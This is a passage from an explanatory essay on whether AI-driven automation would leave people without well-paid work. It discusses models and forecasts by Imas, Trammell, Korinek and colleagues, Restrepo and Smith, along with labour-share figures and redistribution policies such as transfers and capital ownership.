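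Some human work takes very little of the customer's time. A nanny frees time for the parents. Trammell acknowledges in a footnote to the Forethought essay that a musician may have practised for years to play one song. A factory could have a person add a single stitch to each machine-made sweater, though he doubts that many people would value it. His objection about time is therefore strongest for entertainment. For childcare, whether parents want their child to spend the day with a person matters more than how they want to spend their own hours.

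### Too few customers

Time also limits how many people each customer can keep busy. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has 5,840 waking hours a year, so about three full-time workers, each working 1,800 hours a year, could give that person constant one-to-one attention. Four hours of attention a day would take less than one full-time worker.

The total therefore depends on how many people can afford human services. The US has roughly 130 million households. Suppose each household that can afford these services has three members, and each member gets four hours of one-to-one attention a day.

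| Households that can afford human services | Number of households | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 10 percent | 13 million | 32 million |
| Richest 1 percent | 1.3 million | 3.2 million |
| Richest 0.1 percent | 130,000 | 320,000 |

Even the largest of these figures is only a fifth of today's payroll jobs. If the same wealth belonged to a hundredth as many households, it would support a hundredth as many of these jobs, however rich those households were. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans already have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent held no shares in 2022. They also expect the heaviest savers to pull further ahead, which could leave fewer but richer customers for this work.

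But owners can also employ people they never meet. A dinner party may keep a kitchen full of cooks busy, and Veblen's footman was useful to his master while doing almost nothing. An owner could pay thousands of people to restore a cathedral or stage a festival. Those workers would hire others in turn, as in the hypothetical town.

It is less certain that owners would want to keep paying for human work. Imas's argument relies on their desire for things others can't have, but a private beach or a famous old painting can satisfy that desire as well as a large staff can. Trammell points out that human labour is only one of many things in limited supply. When one billionaire buys a Rembrandt from another, the sale doesn't create work for any painter.

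This seems a more serious objection for employment than the one about saving. If a few thousand families owned nearly everything, most people's work would depend on how much those families enjoyed employing others. Tens of millions of households that owned a good part of the machines could support a great many jobs without any of them employing a large personal staff.

### Could demand collapse?

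Imas's "release valve" was an answer to the fear that demand could collapse once workers lose their wages. CitriniResearch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026) made this fear famous. James Van Geelen, the firm's founder, wrote it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah, according to Brady (2026). They present it as a report from June 2028, when US unemployment is 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen by 38 percent. In this scenario, AI lets firms dismiss office workers, who then spend less, and firms with fewer customers replace more workers to save money. Output still appears in the national accounts, but the income from it no longer reaches most households, so commentators call it "Ghost GDP".

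CitriniResearch calls this a scenario, not a prediction. Unemployment would have to more than double between November 2026 and June 2028 to match it. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal arguing that the essay ignored basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works out what a collapse would require. In his example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and owners spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60 percent of all income, people spend 62 cents of an extra dollar on average (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20). People also spend a fixed amount, 38, whatever their income. If firms produce only what they can sell, output is

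38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100.

AI then cuts labour's share to 5 percent, so average spending from an extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents. Lower prices raise the fixed amount only to 40, because owners already have nearly everything they want. Output falls to

40 / (1 − 0.235) = 52.

The economy could produce far more than before, but firms sell only about half as much.

In this example, labour's share wouldn't have to fall nearly so far, because output would drop below 100 once the share fell below about 57 percent. That should make us suspicious of the example. By CitriniResearch's own figures, labour's share of American GDP fell from 64 percent in 1974 to 56 percent in 2024, and the economy grew enormously. The example assumes that nobody invests the money owners save, and that lower prices and new products hardly increase how much people want to buy.

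A second version of Imas's model includes investment. Savings normally push down interest rates until firms borrow the money and invest it, but this fails if rates can't fall far enough. To keep output at 100 after labour's share collapses, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent. Imas considers this unrealistic unless firms find many more profitable investments. Firms probably would find them if AI could replace most workers.

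Imas told Patel that the economy would shrink only if owners reached a point where they wanted to buy nothing more and their unspent money also stayed out of investment. He recalled that when Trammell called his essay "pretty dumb" because these conditions were so implausible, he replied that their implausibility was the point. Imas also expects governments to step in before output falls that far.

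CitriniResearch's scenario leaves out what happens to the money companies save on employees. In one of its own examples, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. The employees lose $30 million, AI companies gain $15 million, and the other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. Total spending falls only if the people who gain this money neither spend nor invest it. They might hold on to it during a financial panic, so AI could plausibly cause a recession, but a permanent collapse would require them to hold on to it forever.

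Imas also discusses *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and his co-authors, which describes how an economy could shrink because people save too little. Young workers pay for the economy's capital by saving part of their wages. If automation lowers their wages, they save less, and the economy ends up with better software but too little equipment. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below where it started. The decline disappears when people save a much larger part of their income. If rich people save as much as Trammell expects, a shortage of capital seems unlikely.

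Heavy saving would not protect jobs. Owners could put nearly all their income into machines that build more machines, and output could grow quickly while hardly anyone hired a tutor or a cook. Imas would prefer every citizen to own a stake in the country's capital that pays dividends and can't be sold, perhaps through a national version of Alaska's fund. This would keep up demand for what machines make and also give far more people the money to pay for one another's work.

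## Would displaced workers find the remaining jobs, and at what pay?

Even if people with money still want to pay for human work, an accountant who loses a job to AI has to find someone who will hire them at a wage they can live on. An economy could have well-paid vacancies that former accountants can't fill, or a job for everyone at $5 a day.

### How quickly can people change occupations?

Korinek and colleagues model how US workers search for new work up to 2030. About 62 percent of American workers have what they call cognitive jobs, in management, the professions, sales and offices. The rest look after people, build, drive, cook or clean. The model leaves out rapid advances in robots, so AI takes over tasks only in cognitive jobs.

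As AI does more cognitive work, firms want fewer cognitive workers at the current wage. Pay falls too slowly to keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off. Employers in other occupations want more staff, and the unemployed apply there too, but with much less success. Korinek and colleagues estimate from government surveys that, in normal times, searching outside one's own group of occupations is only 17 percent as effective as searching within it. Only about one in ten unemployed managers and professionals who find work find it outside the cognitive occupations.

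The paper compares three scenarios without saying how likely each one is.

| Assumptions for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's present work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching outside one's own group | 17% | 8% | 4% |

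In the extreme scenario, AI does or assists with nearly half of today's cognitive work, and workers who look for jobs outside cognitive work rarely find them because so many people are looking at once.

| Results for 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, relative to no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
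| Pay in other jobs, relative to no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in the extreme scenario, and the overall rate is within Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent. Yet other employers are so short of staff that they pay a third more than they would without AI, because former analysts can't easily enter the occupations they are hiring for. Interwar Britain similarly had unfilled servants' jobs while women were unemployed.

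The speed of job losses matters for the same reason. Suppose AI eliminates 10 million American jobs while payers create 10 million others, and each displaced worker takes eight months to find one, about what the median American expected in a survey by Korinek and colleagues. If the jobs disappear over twenty years, about 330,000 of these workers are unemployed at any time, or 0.2 percent of the labour force, compared with 3.3 million if the jobs disappear over two years. With so many people searching at once, each search would probably take longer, and if searches took 18 months, 7.5 million would be unemployed. A slow change also lets older workers retire while young people train for other jobs, as happened after telephone companies stopped needing operators.

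According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion to the paper, the extreme scenario would probably require both rapid adoption and AI that improves itself. The scenario is not a forecast. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought it was better read as a thought experiment, and some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

The model also leaves out the preference for human work. Its cognitive group includes teachers, therapists and registered nurses, and if Imas is right, many of them will keep their jobs even when AI can do their tasks. On the other hand, the model leaves out the possibility that robots take some of the jobs displaced workers move into, and the fall in spending at shops and restaurants when people lose their pay.

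Unemployment of this kind fades as people settle into new occupations, so a few years of it would not count as mass unemployment. But it could last if AI kept taking over new tasks as fast as people learned them, which is one reason Amodei is worried.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

Korinek and colleagues also ran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how fast pay adjusts.

| How fast pay in cognitive jobs adjusts | Pay relative to no AI | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
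|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42% | 2.6% |
| Half the gap closes in a year | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| Half the gap closes in seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% |

If pay adjusts immediately, almost everyone has a job, and the unemployment rate alone would not show any harm AI had done. Pay probably does adjust, but not immediately. Employers rarely cut the pay of people they keep, but displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before.

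### What does comparative advantage guarantee?

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. His argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay on his blog Noahpinion that he reposted in 2026, relies on *comparative advantage*. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they would give up less other work to do it than others would.

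In Smith's example, a unit of computing can produce $1,000 of value in an hour by seeing a patient, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour with a patient. To complete the example, suppose she would produce $50 as an engineer. If the AI sees the patient and the doctor does the engineering, they produce $1,050. If they swap, they produce $2,200. The doctor therefore keeps her patients, even though the AI would produce five times as much value by seeing them.

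This works because computing power is limited, so what is used to see patients can't also be used to design circuits. Smith also expects a much richer society to pay people more, and imagines rich customers readily paying $300 for a haircut.

But comparative advantage guarantees only that both sides can gain from trade. Suppose computing becomes so plentiful that one more unit costs $50. That unit can still do as much for patients as five hours of the doctor's time, so nobody who cares only about the treatment will pay her more than $10 an hour. Hiring her at $9 still saves the clinic a dollar an hour, so her comparative advantage can still get her a job, but the pay may not cover her rent.

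Smith's answer to people who expect very cheap computing is that abundance makes society richer, and the extra spending raises the value of computing's best uses. That is a good reason to think the price of computing won't fall to zero, but it could still fall too low for the doctor to earn a living.

He accepts that the argument can fail if AI competes with people for something both need, as motor vehicles competed with horses for land and their owners' time. AI and people could compete for energy in the same way. An average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, for roughly $1,800. If data centres could earn 50 cents from each kilowatt-hour, they would bid the price up towards that. At 50 cents, the same household would pay about $5,250.

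Smith doubts it will come to that, because the cost of chip factories may limit AI before energy does, and because governments would probably step in. In 2026 he added that he favours some legal limit on the land and energy data centres can use. His case for well-paid work therefore depends partly on government action.

### Wages when computers can do any job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out where wages would settle if computers could do every kind of work and the supply of computing kept growing. A worker would earn at most the cost of doing the same work by computer, so the doctor whose hour of work saves $10 of computing would earn at most $10 an hour. Total output would keep growing with the supply of computing, but wages would not, so labour's share of income would approach zero.

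Restrepo's figures suggest how far labour's share of income could fall. In the model, labour can receive at most half of income once computers match the combined brainpower of all workers, and at most 1 percent once they have a hundred times as much. A 2023 estimate put the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second. Estimates for one human brain range from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so at 10¹⁷ per brain, those computers equalled only about 10,000 brains.

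Estimates of the brain's computing power are hard to turn into a limit on pay. In 2025, a chip that does about 10¹⁵ operations a second cost roughly $2 an hour to rent, so matching a brain would have cost anywhere from $20 to $2,000 an hour. But a computer doesn't need to match a whole brain to check an invoice, so the limit on pay for many office jobs is probably far lower.

Some jobs would remain entirely human. Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy and food, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, such as hospitality and live performance, which doesn't. Computers would eventually do all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, but it might never be worth using them for some supplementary work. This would be good for employment, but wages wouldn't keep rising forever, because a restaurant would replace a waiter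 once he cost more than the computing needed to do his job.

This conclusion depends on Restrepo's assumption that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it wasn't human. Kuttner (2026), who hates talking to AI, writes in *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?* that he waited for a human agent at his phone company, who spent about half an hour on his problem without solving it. He gave up and turned to the AI, which solved it in five minutes.

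Most of us would probably do the same with a phone company. But if some parents want a human piano teacher however good the software gets, no amount of computing can replace her, and her pay can rise with their incomes. Wages for relational work can therefore exceed Restrepo's limit, but only where customers want a person, not just better service.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that if even one essential physical task remained impossible to automate, labour could keep a fixed share of income however much computing grew. In the paper's example, that share equals the weight of physical work in production, so a weight of 20 percent would give workers 20 percent of a growing total. The result requires that robots never become able to do the task, which is a strong assumption over many decades.

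Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before AI. A representative group of workers could always produce things for one another as people did before, so wages in the AI economy couldn't stay below what they would earn that way. Even if total wages held up, though, a lawyer could still lose most of a high income. Workers who left the AI economy would also have to outbid it for land and energy. Restrepo replies that wages and the returns to land together would still rise, but this would help landowners more than tenants.

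### Jobs that pay too little to take

In the town where 990 people want work, a minimum wage above about $20,200 a year would leave some of them unemployed. Full-time work at the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, which applies in Texas, pays about $15,100, so an employer there could legally offer $20,200. California's 2026 minimum of $16.90 comes to about $35,200, so a full-time job paying $20,200 would be illegal there. Moderate minimum wages seem to eliminate few jobs today, but we can't infer much from that about what would happen if the market wage fell to half the minimum.

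Benefits can have a similar effect without making any job illegal. Suppose someone receives $12,000 a year and loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns. A full-time job paying $15,000 would leave her only $7,500 better off, or about $4 an hour, before she pays for travel or childcare. She might reasonably stay at home. If she could keep the whole $12,000, the same job would make her $15,000 better off. So how a government withdraws benefits can matter as much as how generous they are.

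Experts seem to expect many people to leave the labour force. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from economists and AI specialists in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If AI advances extremely fast by 2030, the median forecast is that the share of American adults working or looking for work will fall from about 62 to 55 percent by 2050. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that the forecasters attribute about half of the fall, or 10 million workers, to AI and the rest to ageing and other trends. Adding 10 million people to today's unemployed would raise the unemployment rate from 4 to about 10 percent, but the rate might hardly change if they left the labour force instead.

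These forecasts are much milder than Amodei's. The experts disagree mostly about economics, since differences over how capable AI will be account for only 5.2 percent of the variation, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

### Surplus labour in India

Where most people can't afford to be unemployed, weak demand for labour shows up mainly as low pay. India's official labour survey put unemployment at only 3.2 percent in 2023–24. But 58 percent of workers were self-employed, many of them on small farms or in family shops, and casual labourers earned around $5 a day. Farming employed 46 percent of workers but produced about 18 percent of output, so the average farm worker produced about a quarter as much as the average worker in other sectors.

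When wages are low, employers also hire people for work that is worth little to them. One visitor to an Indian bank found a man whose whole job was to open the door to the cash machine. A second man stood beside him to give directions, and a third was a security guard. If a bank thinks a doorman is worth $2,000 a year, it will hire one at $1,500 but not at $35,000. In 1954, the economist Arthur Lewis described businesses in poor countries that kept messengers sitting outside office doors with almost nothing to do.

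Discretionary jobs like these can multiply when labour is cheap, but they are a poor model of a good outcome. Unlike India, an AI economy would have abundant machine-made goods, so a low wage might buy much more, but it might not buy much housing if land remained scarce.

### Depending on a few payers

Critics of Imas's essay worried that if only a small group could afford human services, everyone else would have to compete to provide them. Some readers called the result servitude.

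The number of payers affects workers' pay and conditions even when total spending doesn't change. Suppose a tutor's lessons are worth $60,000 a year to a family, and her next best job pays $15,000. If fifty such families compete for her, they will bid her pay up towards $60,000. If only one family can afford her, it can offer $16,000 and she will probably accept. She will also find it harder to refuse extra hours or complain about bad treatment, because no other family can afford to hire her.

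Rudolf Laine argues more broadly that AI will give more power to people who already have money. Talent is hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and for most of Blue Origin's history he had much more money to invest than Musk did, but SpaceX did far better. Once anyone with enough money can run thousands of copies of a brilliant AI engineer, the wealthy will be able to buy results more reliably, and people who start with only their abilities will find it harder to catch up.

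Laine expects ordinary people to lose influence over governments as well. States have had good reason to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content, because those citizens ran the factories, paid taxes and could go on strike. A state that relied on AI would have less reason to do either.

Pensioners are a partial answer to this. They do little paid work, yet because they vote, they receive some of the largest transfers in rich democracies. But Laine points out that only about 13 percent of the world's people live in liberal democracies, and that even those democracies have to compete with states that spend less on their citizens.

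Jobs that survive because payers like having people around would not restore workers' lost influence. A strike by private tutors would annoy some rich parents, but it wouldn't cut off the electricity. Restrepo observes that "we would not be missed" in the world he describes, whereas today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

### Creating more payers

Spreading income more widely would let more people hire one another. In the same town, the machines' owners receive $50 million a year and spend a fifth of it on human work, while everyone else spends half their income on it. Suppose the government taxes the owners $10 million and divides the money equally among the 990 workers. The owners now spend $8 million on human work. Total wages, *W*, in millions of dollars, become

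*W* = 8 + 0.5(*W* + 10), so *W* = 26.

The wage at which everyone has a job rises from about $20,200 to $26,300, and each worker also receives about $10,100 from the government. If 100 people decide they can now afford not to work, the other 890 earn about $29,200 each from the same spending. The owners still receive $50 million before tax, because the workers buy more machine-made goods.

The wage rises only because the workers spend a larger part of the transfer on human work than the owners would have. If they spent a tenth of it that way, total wages would fall to $18 million. Hubmer has evidence that richer households' spending is more labour-intensive, which suggests that a transfer could lower wages. But richer households also save much more of their income, so a transfer would probably increase demand for human work overall, though nobody has measured this for an economy where machines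 can do most jobs.

In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues estimate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI, and leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent better off. The transfer would be roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. If AI replaced many workers while making production only slightly cheaper, the compensation could use up most of the gains, as in one case in the paper where it takes 84 percent of them.

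Karger and colleagues found that experts strongly favour targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supports a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Retraining helps an analyst become an electrician, but it doesn't help someone whose new occupation pays too little. A job guarantee would make the government the payer of last resort and would raise pay elsewhere, since private employers would have to match its wages. It could also create many jobs that even the people doing them couldn't justify.

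A basic income would let people refuse bad jobs, but they would depend on the government to keep paying it. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers policies on capital ownership, taxes and support for people who are laid off. If Laine is right about power, owning shares has an advantage over receiving a yearly payment, because a government can usually cut a benefit more easily than it can confiscate shares. People would also need to acquire the shares while their work still gave them some bargaining power.
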